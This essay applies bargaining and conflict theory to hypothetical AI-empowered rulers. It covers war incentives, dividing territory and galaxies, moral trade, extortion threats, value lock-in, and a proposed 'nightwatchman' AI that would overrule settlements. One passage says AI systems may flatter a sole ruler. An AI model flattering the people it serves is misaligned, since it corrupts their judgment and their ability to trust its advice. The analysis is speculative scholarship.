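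Suppose one agreement gives Ada 0.6 of the yearly benefits and Ben 0.4, and the other gives Ada 0.4 and Ben 0.6. While they argue, neither gets any benefits, and each loses a further 0.1 a year. In the model, if they don't settle immediately, the average wait in years is 0.2 divided by the annual rate at which they discount the future. That is four years if they value next year's benefits 5% less than this year's, twenty years at 1%, and two hundred years at 0.1%.

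Fearon's model allows only two possible agreements, partly to keep the mathematics simple, and he admits that real states can usually invent compromises. The restriction is more realistic when the stake cannot be divided. Patience would also do less than usual to help the rulers cooperate. They might care about the next billion years, which gives them a reason to hold out, but they would make the permanent decision only once, so nobody could punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate next time.

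The same paper also implies that neither side has a reason to bargain hard over an agreement if neither expects it to last. Each may as well sign anything or stall forever. So if Ben accepts a ban on starships after one afternoon of talks, Ada should worry that he doesn't expect it to last.

Fearon's model gives both states the same patience, but Ben can wait and Cleo can't. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), cites later work in which Toft argues that such differences in time horizon could lead to civil wars. That might happen here. Cleo is eighty, so an offer from Ben to give her the AI she wants in thirty years is worth nothing to her. If both simply waited, she would probably have to give in first. But she could also fight while she is still alive, and she would be risking fewer years of life than a younger ruler would, so Ben would be unwise to push his advantage too far.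 Her impatience also means that she would settle for less if he has anything to offer her soon.

Tingley ran his own experiment on patience and shifting power. He paired students anonymously, and one student in each pair offered the other a share of a prize, which the other could accept or reject. A rejection cost both of them a fifth of one round's prize, and a computer then drew lots to decide who would own the prize from then on. The student making the offer had a 30% chance of winning that draw in the first round and a 70% chance in every later round, so the other student's advantage lasted only one round. To vary patience, Tingley gave some pairs a 30% chance of playing each further round and others a 70% chance.

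Once the students had some practice, they rejected 51% of first offers when the game was likely to be short and 63% when it was likely to be long, a gap that chance might explain. The gap was clearer among offers of at least half the prize, of which they rejected 45% and 61%. So students who expected a longer future chose the wasteful option more often, as the theory predicts. They also rejected many offers in the short game, where the theory predicts a deal, partly because the offers were stingier than it assumes. Each treatment had only 36 students, who went home with around $20, so the experiment is weak evidence about people deciding what happens to galaxies.

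### The cost of standing guard

Fighting can be rational even when the stake can be divided perfectly. Most models of bargaining assume that fighting uses up resources but preparing to fight does not. Powell describes what happens when preparing uses them up too. Suppose Ada and Ben each hold half of everything, which together yields 1 unit a year. Each spends 0.05 a year guarding against the other, which leaves each with 0.45. If they fought, each would have an even chance of winning. The war would permanently destroy 0.06 of the yearly total, and the winner would take the remaining 0.94 a year and no longer need to guard. Fighting would therefore give each of them 0.47 a year on average, so both would rather fight than keep guarding forever.

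When two sides are evenly matched and patient, war is worthwhile if it destroys less than they together spend on guarding, here 0.10. If attacking first gives an advantage, war can be worthwhile even when it destroys somewhat more than that. This too is a commitment problem. Ada and Ben would each have 0.5 if both stood down their guards and left each other alone, but neither can trust the other to do so.

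President Eisenhower took this reasoning seriously. In 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of keeping enough weapons to deter the Soviet Union, if it went on indefinitely, would "either drive us to war" or into some kind of dictatorship. He wondered whether the United States might then have a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment it could choose. The United States did not start a war, and the two countries guarded against each other for nearly four more decades.

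Patience makes this problem worse as well. Real wars do much of their damage once, and then people rebuild. Suppose a war would destroy three years' worth of everything the two rulers produce but do no lasting harm. For a ruler who discounts the future at 5% a year, this is as bad as losing 0.15 of the total every year, so war is worth about 0.43 to him and he keeps the peace. At a discount rate of 1%, it is only as bad as losing 0.03 a year, so war is worth about 0.49 and he attacks. Ben is the most patient of the three, so on these figures he would also be the most likely to start a war.

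Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that those who settle peacefully share what there is today but give up the chance of a permanent advantage. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, built a model in which the loser of a war can never challenge the winner again. The two sides are identical and neither is in decline, so war can break out without any shift in power, provided they care enough about the future. In many other models, the threat of later punishment deters cheating and keeps the peace. That threat doesn't work here because a side that has lost everything can't punish anyone. McBride and Skaperdas also ran a laboratory experiment in which people chose between a certain payment from settling and an uncertain one from conflict. People chose conflict more often when the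 game was more likely to continue.

These models rely heavily on the winner eliminating the loser for good. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) object that most wars don't end this way. By their count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 stopped short of total victory. A war that ends in a truce leaves both sides poorer and still having to guard against each other. A war among AI-backed rulers might be more decisive if one side could disable the other's machines in an hour. But a loser who had hidden copies of an AI around the world would be harder to eliminate than an army, and the winner might have to keep searching for the copies.

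A third ruler also changes the calculation, so Ben can't simply apply the two-person figures. If he defeats Ada, he still has to guard against Cleo, who has watched him use up his weapons. He would have to defeat both before he could stop maintaining defenses, and Cleo would have strong reason to help Ada before Ada lost. Having three rulers creates other dangers, since two may join forces against one.

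AI might not make guarding cheap, either. Robots might cost very little, but winning a fight often depends on how many you have compared with your rival. In one model that Baliga and Sjöström present, each side's chance of winning is its share of all the guns. If rulers' weapons work like that, halving the price of a robot mostly leads each side to buy more of them. A way for rulers to check what the others were building would probably reduce the cost of guarding more than cheaper robots would.

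### Odds and scales

Powell's coin toss needs the two sides to agree about each side's chance of winning. Suppose Ben thinks he has a 70% chance and Ada thinks she has a 60% chance. If a war would still destroy a fifth of the stake, Ben thinks fighting is worth 0.56 of the stake to him, and Ada thinks it is worth 0.48 to her. A coin that gives Ben at least a 56% chance leaves Ada at most 44%, so no coin satisfies them both.

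In theory, two rational people with the same evidence should reach the same estimate of the odds, and Fearon argues that, if so, only private information can make their estimates differ. Good AI might help by working out the odds from a shared set of facts. But each side has a reason to withhold its most valuable facts. If Ada tells Ben about a secret way into his computers, he will close it, and if she merely hints that she has one, he may think she is bluffing. The war might also involve weapons that nobody has used before, and even honest experts could differ widely about the results.

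The less a war would cost two rulers, the less they have to disagree about who would win for a deal to fail. Rulers with vast aims differ from states most in how little a war might cost them, because Fearon measures costs relative to the value of what is at stake. Suppose a war would delay Ben's plans by a century and do no other harm. If he expects happy minds to flourish for a billion years, he would lose one ten-millionth of what he cares about. If Ada's only aim were to keep the stars empty, the war might cost her nothing that mattered to her. The bargaining range would then be almost too narrow to find. If each of them thought their own chance of winning was 51%, no coin toss, fair or weighted, could satisfy both.

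The chance that a war would kill everyone is a strong reason not to fight. Ada wants to preserve human life on Earth, and Ben can't fill galaxies if he's dead and his machines are wrecked. If both believed that a war had a 10% chance of ending everything they cared about, the bargaining range would disappear only if each thought they had more than about a 56% chance of winning if it didn't. The danger of their weapons may therefore be the rulers' best reason to keep the peace, and a ruler who found a safe way to win would no longer have that reason.

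These sums also assume that each ruler can measure everything they value on a single scale. Ada would have to say how much of what she values would survive if the stars stayed empty but half of humanity died. She may have no answer, or may refuse to compare the two. She may also count whatever Ben does with his half as a loss to her, so that an equal split leaves her with much less than 0.5. *Towards an Economic Theory of Destabilization War* (Gries and Haake, 2016) suggests that conflicts last longer when a side's aims include beliefs it regards as irrevocable. Powell's argument doesn't strictly need payments or trades, because a coin toss would risk only what a war would risk anyway. But Ada would have to agree to the toss, and some people would never settle a cause that way, even if they would die fighting for it.

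## Can each ruler fix his own values in his own territory?

Ada, Ben and Cleo could avoid both the war and the coin toss by not deciding together. Each would take a share of Earth, the solar system or the galaxies beyond, and run it for ever by his or her own values. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, recommends compromise to rivals whose values differ. The case for dividing territory is strong if the rulers care only about their own shares, but weaker if they mind what the others do with theirs.

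### The Milky Way for one side, the rest for the other

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a society in which most people have fairly ordinary moral views, while a small group wants to maximise total happiness. The majority takes the Milky Way and turns it into a paradise that most people today would recognise. The small group takes all the other reachable galaxies and fills them with happy minds. Each side gets nearly everything it wanted, because the majority had little use for distant galaxies and the small group gives up only one galaxy out of what may be billions.

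The arrangement works because the two sides want different parts of the same resources. Forethought lists other differences that would also allow a deal. One group may want rocky planets to live on while another wants to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Some people care more about having things soon, and some are more willing to gamble on a galaxy that aliens may already have taken. Ben and Cleo differ in when they want resources. Suppose they have equal shares and he lends her all his computers for the next fifty years. Leaving growth aside, he gives up a tiny part of the billion years he hopes for, and she gets twice as many computers working on medicine while she is still alive to benefit.

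Other rulers would find it harder. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models an auction of space among three types of powerful people. "Easygoers" want a pleasant Milky Way and care little about the rest. "Bodhisattvas", whose aim is similar to Ben's, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings. No amount of space satisfies "rivals" either, but they want it for purposes that don't serve the bodhisattvas' aim, such as keeping it untouched, as Ada wants to do. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, and the other two types divide the cheap distant ones in proportion to their numbers.

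If bodhisattvas and rivals each made up one person in 10,000, the essay's illustrative figure, only about one random trio in 1,700 would include either. Most trios could then divide the universe with little trouble. But that estimate is close to a guess, because the essay's range for bodhisattvas runs from one person in four to one in a million. People who seize power also aren't a random sample, and desires that can never be fully satisfied may become more common as people get richer.

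### Selling changes in how you run your share

The rulers could keep bargaining after a split, because each can offer to change something in his own territory that bothers another. A moral trade is an exchange that each side thinks makes the world better by its own moral view. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor and eats meat because it's convenient. She offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he gives up meat, and he agrees. Paul still thinks animals don't matter morally, but his small sacrifice now sends several hundred dollars a year to poor people. Victoria roughly doubles what she achieves for animals at a modest cost.

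Ord's own definition is a little broader. It covers any trade that a difference in moral views makes possible, including one where Victoria pays a stranger to stop eating meat.

People with opposite views on a question can still trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they both give the money instead to Oxfam, a charity they both like. Even if each thought their own side's campaigners were twice as effective as the other side's, they should still switch as long as they thought a dollar to Oxfam did more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. Ada and Ben could do the same with whatever they spend on thwarting each other.

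Real moral trades have been rare and small. In the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections, thousands of people used websites to offer vote swaps. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely fought state, for example, could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to match Republican donations against Democratic ones and send both to charity, but it closed before matching any, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law, which wouldn't constrain rulers.

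They would still have to trust each other. Ord points out that Victoria has to know both that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. A contract or an inspection can help check his diet, but neither can show what he would have done without the deal. Suppose Ada pays Ben to launch nothing for a century. Ben is patient and may have meant to spend the century planning anyway, in which case her payment changed nothing.

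Distance also makes checking harder. Forethought's *a nightwatchman on every probe* describes a deal between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl runs the happy minds that Andy wants, and Andy runs copies of Earl. If Andy cheated, Earl would keep his side of the bargain for about two million years before the news reached him. Even then he might not find out, because a computer running one sort of mind may look the same from far away as a computer running another.

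### One good for two creeds

Forethought calls two sets of values resource-compatible when the same resources can largely satisfy both at once. If one ruler cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, they could build a single society whose people are both blissful and wise, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. Suppose each ruler owns half the land, and the joint society achieves 90% of what each could have achieved with all of it. Each then gets 0.9 instead of the 0.5 he would get by using his half separately.

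Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* points out that two people with equal shares can at most double what they have this way, and that a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal by the standards of a hundred different creeds. So three rulers with equal shares could at most triple theirs. A hybrid good may also use few resources. If Cleo were willing to live on as a digital mind, the computer that kept her alive and happy would please Ben too, but running it would use hardly any of his galaxies.

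Forethought's example suggests that rulers with similar beliefs may find such goods less easily than rulers with different ones. Annie and Bob both think worship is the most important thing, but they worship different gods. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Claudia can make a deal, for instance by surrounding Annie's temples with protected forest. Annie and Bob can't, because nobody can worship both gods in a single act, and neither of them wants anything else much.

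The two Bens who disagreed about which happy minds to create are in the same position. If each thinks only the kind he favors is worth having, and always wants more of it, then neither values what the other builds and they have nothing to trade.

Annie and Bob needn't fight, since the earlier calculations show that half each is better than war. But rulers with similar creeds have one less reason to keep the peace, because they gain less from trading with each other. Bob wouldn't miss Annie as a trading partner, as Claudia would.

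### Things that all three want a little

Rulers may also share some weak preferences. In an example from Forethought's paper on moral public goods, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of himself, which nobody else values, or with happy, flourishing strangers, whom everyone values a thousandth as much as copies of themselves. If each decides separately, everyone makes copies. If they all agree to make strangers instead, each gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million galaxies of strangers, which he values a thousand times as much. Forethought calls such goods moral public goods because they benefit everyone who cares about them, no matter who provides them.

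*The value of moral diversity* gives a condition for such a deal. Suppose each ruler's satisfaction is x + m × y, where x is what he spends on his own project and y is what all the rulers together spend on the shared good. The multiplier m is how much he values a dollar of y relative to a dollar of x. If N rulers each move one dollar to the shared good, each loses 1 and gains m × N, so the deal is worth making only if N is at least 1/m.

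Three rulers will all contribute only if m is at least one third. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo would all like the billions of people they rule to have richer and more interesting lives, but each values a dollar spent on that a fifth as much as a dollar spent on his or her own project, so m is one fifth. If each gives a dollar, each gets back 0.6 of a dollar's worth, so they keep their money. Ten rulers who cared exactly as much about their people would each get back two dollars' worth, so they would pay, and their people would be better off.

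Forethought guesses that m could be anywhere between one and a millionth, with each tenfold range equally likely. On that guess, three rulers would have reason to fund about 8% of the goods they all mildly want, and a thousand rulers would have reason to fund about half.

This result depends on the assumption that nobody ever has enough of his own project. If a ruler can satisfy all his own wishes, he spends what is left on the shared good even if he rules alone. Some people also seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good it does. Forethought notes that donors rarely give a much larger share after learning that charities are more effective than they thought. A deal that let the same spending buy three times as much of the shared good wouldn't change how much such a person spends on it.

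A small group does make it easier to prevent free-riding. In an appendix to the same work, Forethought considers 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good 1% as much as a dollar spent on themselves. They may sign a contract under which each signer pays a dollar, but only if at least 900 people sign. A successful contract gives everyone nine dollars' worth of benefit, yet in the model it succeeds only about a third of the time, because each person hopes that enough others will sign without him. Three rulers can agree that nobody pays unless all three do. Each then knows that the deal would fail without him, so he can't benefit from the others' contributions without making his own.

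Even so, a ruler who could alter his own mind might arrange in advance to stop caring about the good. The other two would then have no reason to include him, and might provide the good from their own resources.

### What crosses a border

Spillovers are a bigger problem for Ada, Ben and Cleo than finding things to swap. A spillover is an effect of what one ruler does in his own share on something another ruler cares about. In its nightwatchman essay, Forethought supposes that star systems are easy to defend, so nobody need fear conquest, but still finds ways for one settlement to harm all the others. Settlers racing for territory might burn up the energy of whole stars to make their ships slightly faster. A reckless settlement might set off something that destroyed everybody, if physics allows it. A settlement might also create suffering on an enormous scale, and its neighbours could not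 easily stop it because its star system would be easy to defend too.

Suffering in another star system doesn't endanger the neighbours or take anything from them. It harms them only because they care about it. Ada objects to Ben's digital minds for the same reason, so moving the minds further away doesn't help.

Whether a split is still worth having depends on how strongly each side objects. Suppose Ada and Ben are dividing Earth and the other planets. Ada wants villages where people live and die much as they always have. Ben wants room for computers that run happy digital minds. Ada thinks the computers are a desecration, and Ben thinks it is cruel to let villagers die of old age when medicine could save them. Let a be Ada's loss from each unit of resources Ben uses, divided by her gain from each unit she uses herself, and let b be the same ratio for Ben. If a is 2, Ada loses as much from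 each unit Ben uses as she gains from two of her own. Each ratio involves only one ruler's gains and losses, so nobody has to decide whether Ada's feelings are stronger than Ben's.

If everything they are dividing counts as 1 and Ada gets a share s, she gains s and loses a × (1 − s). She therefore prefers the split to leaving everything unused if s/(1 − s) is more than a. Ben gains 1 − s and loses b × s, so he prefers the split if s/(1 − s) is less than 1/b. Some value of s satisfies them both only if a is less than 1/b, so a × b must be less than 1. Using only part of the resources doesn't change this, because the condition depends only on the ratio between the two shares.

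The table shows what each ruler would get in two cases. As before, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and the war destroys a fifth of everything.

| Outcome | Ada (a = 2) | Ben (b = 0.25) | Ada (a = 2) | Ben (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything unused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half each | −0.5 | 0.375 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Three quarters to Ada | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| War | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

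When Ben minds Ada's villages only slightly (b = 0.25), a × b is 0.5, and any split that gives Ada between two thirds and four fifths is better for both rulers than leaving everything unused. If she gets three quarters, for example, the net value is 0.25 for her and 0.0625 for him.

Ben may not accept Ada having three quarters, because a war would give him 0.3 on average. He would accept 45% for himself, which is worth about 0.31 to him after subtracting what he dislikes about her villages. Ada would then get −0.35, which is better than the −0.4 she expects from a war but worse than if neither of them had built anything.

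When both mind strongly (a = b = 2), a × b is 4 and no split is better for both than leaving everything unused. Splitting the resources equally gives each ruler −0.5, while a war gives each −0.4 on average. The war does better only because it destroys a fifth of the resources, and on balance both would rather that nobody had them. They could get the same result without a war by tossing a coin for four fifths of the resources and abandoning the rest. Abandoning everything would be better still, giving each 0.

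But Ada and Ben each gain 0.5 by using their own half, whatever the other does, so unless something binds them, both will build and each will end up at −0.5.

In these sums, an objection grows in proportion to the amount of the thing objected to. But Ada might mind a single digital mind nearly as much as a trillion. Cutting Ben's share would then do little for her, and if he gets any share at all, he might as well get a large one. The sums also don't fit the stars very well, because Ada wants the stars left unused.

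Moral trade could make a and b smaller. Suppose Ben promises never to make digital minds that imitate living people, and Ada promises medicine to any villager who asks for it. Suppose also that each promise lowers the value of its maker's own share by a tenth and cuts the other ruler's objection from 2 to 0.5. An even split would now give each of them 0.45 − 0.25, or 0.2. A deal like this can make a split worthwhile when a ruler objects to how the other does something, but it can't help much if Ada objects to digital minds as such.

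### Threats

A ruler who knows what another abhors could also use that knowledge for extortion. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Moral trade is different because both sides prefer the result to what would have happened without each other.

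A ruler can make a threat that would harm another ruler far more than herself. Suppose each of the three rulers holds a third of everything. Cleo doesn't care about digital minds, and she threatens to use 1% of all resources to make ones that suffer. If Ben thinks using resources to make suffering minds is twenty times as bad as using them to make happy minds is good, the threat is as bad for him as losing a fifth of everything. He would be better off handing over half of his own share than letting her do it, even though she risks only the 1%.

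Ben might do better to make it known that he never gives in to threats. If Cleo believed him, she would have nothing to gain by threatening him. If she didn't, she might threaten him and, when he refused, carry out the threat so that Ada would take the next one seriously. Forethought stresses that if bad things count for more than good ones, a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. People with decent values may also be less willing to make threats, and so they would tend to lose resources to people who are more willing.

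A split makes some threats easier to carry out. In her own territory, Cleo could create the suffering minds without being observed, behind defences that Ben couldn't get through.

The rulers might ban threats, but they would have trouble deciding what counts as one. Ord mentions somebody who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ada could offer to add hospitals to her villages for a price, and Ben would have to guess whether she had left them out on principle or to get him to pay for them. Ord doubts that such tricks would do more harm than good, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers made things worse. That is a reasonable answer for vegetarians, who can keep their money, but if Ben stops offering to pay Cleo, she can still build. Forethought isn't convinced that everyone would accept a legal system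 that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. It also says it has not looked into threats closely, and that little public work exists on them, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely.

### Fix values now, or keep thinking?

Rulers may disagree about when to stop reconsidering their values. Ben still has to work out which minds are happiest, and might prefer to think for a few thousand years before he fills any galaxies. Ada might want to fix her values at once because she thinks leaving the question open is dangerous. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* says that failing to lock in one's values might seem "morally reckless", given that fascists might take over later, though a fascist could make the same argument about liberals.

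The case for waiting is that a ruler who fixes values now also locks in any mistakes in them. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas. Forethought suspects that moral progress may work the same way. If so, rulers who live forever and design their successors and subjects to agree with them would end moral progress. A ruler might eventually edit his own mind as well. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would shake it, and a party loyalist might do something similar to prove his loyalty.

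Dividing territory would let Ada fix her values this year and Ben take as long as he liked, but he could not go on reconsidering the border. If star systems are easy to defend, the first division becomes permanent whether or not anyone has finished thinking. Suppose Cleo sells Ben her claim to every distant galaxy for the best medical research available. Two centuries later she is healthy and rich, has everything she wanted for herself, and finds that she cares about a cause that could use a million galaxies. Ben has no reason to give her any back. Forethought similarly argues that people who bargain before they are rich may settle for things they soon have enough of, and would ask for much more later.

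Separate territories might also worsen each ruler's thinking. A sole ruler may have only people who depend on him and AI systems that flatter him around him. Forethought argues that equals who disagree would challenge him, and that a ruler with unusual values might notice something important that the others had missed. It expects most of the benefit of having equals to come from the first ten to a hundred, so going from one ruler to three should help somewhat. But this helps only if the rulers keep talking, and rulers who have agreed to leave one another alone forever may not bother.

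AI could speed up part of this work, such as finding the best arguments for every creed in history, but perhaps not all of it. *How long is the long reflection?*, a November 2026 essay from Forethought, argues that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". If that's right, Ben can't do his thousand years of thinking in a week, which makes his caution harder to reconcile with Cleo's impatience.

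Finally, a ruler who has fixed his beliefs can no longer change his mind about spillovers. Suppose that after five hundred years Ben discovers that the people in Ada's villages are much less happy than anyone had realised. If she has made her convictions unshakeable, showing her the evidence will have no effect, and he will have to pay her, threaten her or put up with it.

### An open territory beside a fixed one

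A ruler who stays open to changing his values has to survive long enough to benefit from it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, examines whether people with good values would lose out to ruthless ones over the very long run. He starts from an optimistic idea, the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power and differ from them only in how they finally use it. If that is right, Ben loses nothing by keeping his options open, because he can grow and arm as fast as any neighbour and decide later how to use his power.

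Carlsmith gives several reasons why the assumption might fail. His main example is a "locust", someone who wants only to spread and consume as fast as possible. A locust might burn up an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which nobody who wanted to use the galaxy would do. Ordinary rivals can agree to limit their weapons or not to waste resources in a race, because they all lose from such competition, but a locust enjoys the race and won't agree. A ruler who never asks whether his methods cause suffering may also beat one who stops to check, even if the first ruler would be horrified by the answer.

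A small difference in growth can produce a large difference in strength if it lasts. If two territories started level, and the fixed, expansionist one grew by 5% a year while the open one grew by 4%, the fixed one would be about 2.6 times as strong after a century and about 120 times as strong after five. The gap would matter much less if defence were easy, because the stronger side still couldn't take the weaker side's territory. Forethought's picture of permanent shares depends on defence being easy. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that war in space favours the defender, and he is surprised that they are so sure.

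Openness to changing values could also be an advantage. Carlsmith suggests that some value systems may not care much whether their successors share their values, and so can save the resources that others use to prevent change. On that view, the territory with fixed values needs the extra resources. Ada would have to check the AI that runs her villages indefinitely. She would also have to protect human bodies, which Carlsmith lists as a weakness that other competitors might not have.

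Ada also has reason to be nervous if Ben keeps an open mind. She would be signing a treaty with him as he is now, and he has said that he may think differently in a thousand years. He might become fonder of her villages, or he might decide that she has no right to keep them. If he fixed his values when she fixed hers, she would at least know what values her neighbour would have.

Forethought proposes a compromise that would fix only a few rules. Every ship that leaves the solar system would carry a "nightwatchman", an AI strong enough to overrule everyone in the new settlement. It would stop them from seizing other people's star systems, endangering the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale, and otherwise let them live as they pleased. Forethought admits that this is a lock-in. Permanent rules might prevent moral progress, but a bad actor might rewrite rules that are too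 easy to change. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without a guarantee that the AI would enforce those rules and no others.

Even a list that short would restart the disagreement between Ada and Ben. Ben would want the rule against suffering to cover his digital minds, and perhaps Ada's dying villagers. Ada might think that digital minds can't suffer, and that growing old and dying is part of a human life. Each could keep most of their own values at home, but they would have to agree on what the rule meant before either could be left alone.

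## Can a dispute over expanding into space be split?

The dispute over Ben's ships is harder to settle with separate territories than the one over his computers on Earth. Ada objects to anyone settling the stars, however far away, and once the ships have left she may have no way to bring them back. Whether she and Ben can still reach a deal depends on why she objects and on some physics, which means that a few of the possible deals would require Ben to give up surprisingly little.

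### Why go, and why stay?

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimates that if ten billion people could live around each star in our local supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay in settling it would forgo about a hundred trillion possible lives, and far more if digital minds could live there. Ben would agree with all of this. But Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of them, while extinction would waste them all. He estimates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

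Ada could answer that people who never exist miss nothing, so an empty galaxy harms nobody. The argument that expansion helps a civilisation survive should interest her more. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) point out in *Eternity in six hours* that a nearby supernova could wipe out a civilisation living around only a few stars, and a war could wipe out one living in a single galaxy.

Others think expansion would make people less safe. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that the rockets that carry people into space also carry nuclear warheads, and that anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can steer one towards it. He expects colonies on other planets to drift away from Earth and become armed rivals, so he would put off colonising space. The philosopher Émile Torres, in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018), makes a similar argument about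 settling other stars. Settlers would turn into different species with different beliefs. No government could keep the peace among them, because messages would take years or millennia to arrive, and each settlement might attack its neighbours for fear of being attacked first.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan partly addresses Torres's objection. Their ships would fly straight from home to distant galaxies, so at most two steps would separate the founders from any colony, and values would have fewer chances to drift along the way. But the colonies' values would still have billions of years to drift after the ships arrived.

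If Ada is mainly afraid of expansion, Ben can try to make it safer, but no safety measure will satisfy her if she thinks the stars should stay as they are.

### One launch is enough

Ada's goal of keeping the stars empty is harder to secure than Ben's, because a single launch by any of the three rulers would end the ban. If each ruler had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking it each century, the ban would have about a 74% chance of lasting 10,000 years and less than a one in a trillion chance of lasting a million years.

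Launching might also be easy. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a machine, which they assume weighs 30 grams, that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds. It needs a rocket to slow down at its destination. The whole probe would weigh 35 tonnes if the rocket ran on nuclear fission and the probe flew at half the speed of light, or about 5 kilograms if the rocket ran on antimatter and the probe flew at 99% of the speed of light. Robots would take the planet Mercury apart in about 31 years to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, with each batch of collectors powering the mining for the next. The swarm could then power giant electromagnetic guns that launch probes to every galaxy within range in between half an hour and six hours, depending on the type of rocket.

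Ben wouldn't need all that power. On the same figures, a billionth of the swarm's output would be enough to launch a pair of fission probes, the number meant for one galaxy, about every four hours. If only one probe arrived, that might be enough, because it could build its own collectors and send out more probes.

These figures may be much too optimistic. If the smallest workable machine weighed 500 tonnes, the same launches would use the swarm's entire output for about 900 to 11,000 years. Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are about rocket efficiency and the dust between galaxies. Ten times as much coarse dust would make it hard to get beyond our own small group of galaxies. But all these figures are for reaching every galaxy in range. A ruler who only wanted to break a ban could do it with far fewer launches.

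Ada might not be able to undo a launch. If Ben's probe left at 80% of the speed of light and she sent one at 99% ten years later, hers would catch up about 42 years after its launch. If both flew at 99%, hers would never catch his. A radio message would overtake any probe, but Ben could build probes that ignored messages. Even with faster ships, Ada would have to find every probe he had sent.

Ada's best chance is therefore to stop Ben before he launches. Three rulers in one solar system can watch one another, and a gun that fires 35-tonne probes at half the speed of light would presumably be hard to hide. Armstrong and Sandberg think an escape is more likely once people live around several stars. They suggest that a government could prevent one by first sending "police probes" to most of the reachable universe, where they would stay almost unnoticed and stop anyone from building. Ada would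 then have to launch a huge fleet of her own to keep Ben's ships at home.

### Dividing the sky

Ben could offer to leave part of the sky alone. How much that is worth to Ada depends on what she wants from it.

Suppose Ada wants people on Earth always to be able to look up at a natural night sky. Almost everything that people can see without a telescope belongs to the Local Group, the 55 galaxies, including our own, that gravity holds together. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that a ship leaving now at close to the speed of light could reach any of about 20 billion galaxies. Ben could promise never to touch the Local Group and give up only about three billionths of them. If he sent a probe to a galaxy a billion light years away, it would take more than a billion years to get there, and light from his settlements would take at least as long to come back. Even with a telescope,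 Ada would see no change in that galaxy for more than two billion years, and Earth will probably be too hot to live on by then.

Now suppose that Ada wants as many galaxies as possible left empty and values each one equally. The Local Group is then worth almost nothing to her, but she and Ben can still divide the rest. An even split gives each of them 0.5 of what they want, more than the 0.4 each expected from a war in the earlier examples. This would be an ordinary dispute over shares, except that Ada would have to trust Ben to keep his ships on his side of a border she could never patrol.

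Finally, suppose that a single settled star would spoil everything for Ada, much as one new house can spoil a wilderness. No division of the sky would then satisfy her. Her threat to fight is also weaker than Ben's, because she could win a war and still fail to stop his probes. If each had an even chance of winning, but Ben got a probe away in half of the wars he lost, the sky would stay untouched only a quarter of the time. She might therefore accept a lottery that gave her, say, a 30% chance of a permanent ban on settlement. If she lost the lottery, though, she would be tempted to attack at once, like the loser of the earlier coin toss.

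A treaty dividing space would have to cover every region that ships could reach, because unassigned galaxies could reopen the dispute. In the United States, a compromise over slavery divided the existing territory, but westward expansion repeatedly reopened the conflict.

### Waiting ten thousand years

The rulers could also split the dispute over time by agreeing that nobody may leave the solar system for the next 10,000 years. A ruler who wants to expand could still reach almost as many galaxies afterward.

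Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so some galaxies are already too far away for anything leaving now to reach, even at the speed of light. Ord puts the limit at about 16.5 billion light years, shrinking by about one light year every year. Volume changes with the cube of distance, so the share of reachable space that Ben loses each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year. Over a 10,000-year moratorium, Ben would lose about 0.0002% of the galaxies he could have reached. That is still some 30,000 galaxies, each with many billions of stars. The loss would reach about 0.02% after a million years, 2% after a hundred million and 20% after a billion.

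Ben might gain more than that by using the time to build faster ships. The number of galaxies in range also grows with the cube of a ship's speed, so raising the top speed from 50% to 51% of the speed of light would add about 6%.

Ben might not want to use most of the galaxies soon. Erasing a bit of computer memory takes less energy when the surroundings are colder, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that a civilisation that waited 500 billion years could in principle do about a trillion times as much computing with the same energy, though other limits might apply first and some physicists doubt the idea. But Ben would still have to reach the galaxies before they moved out of range.

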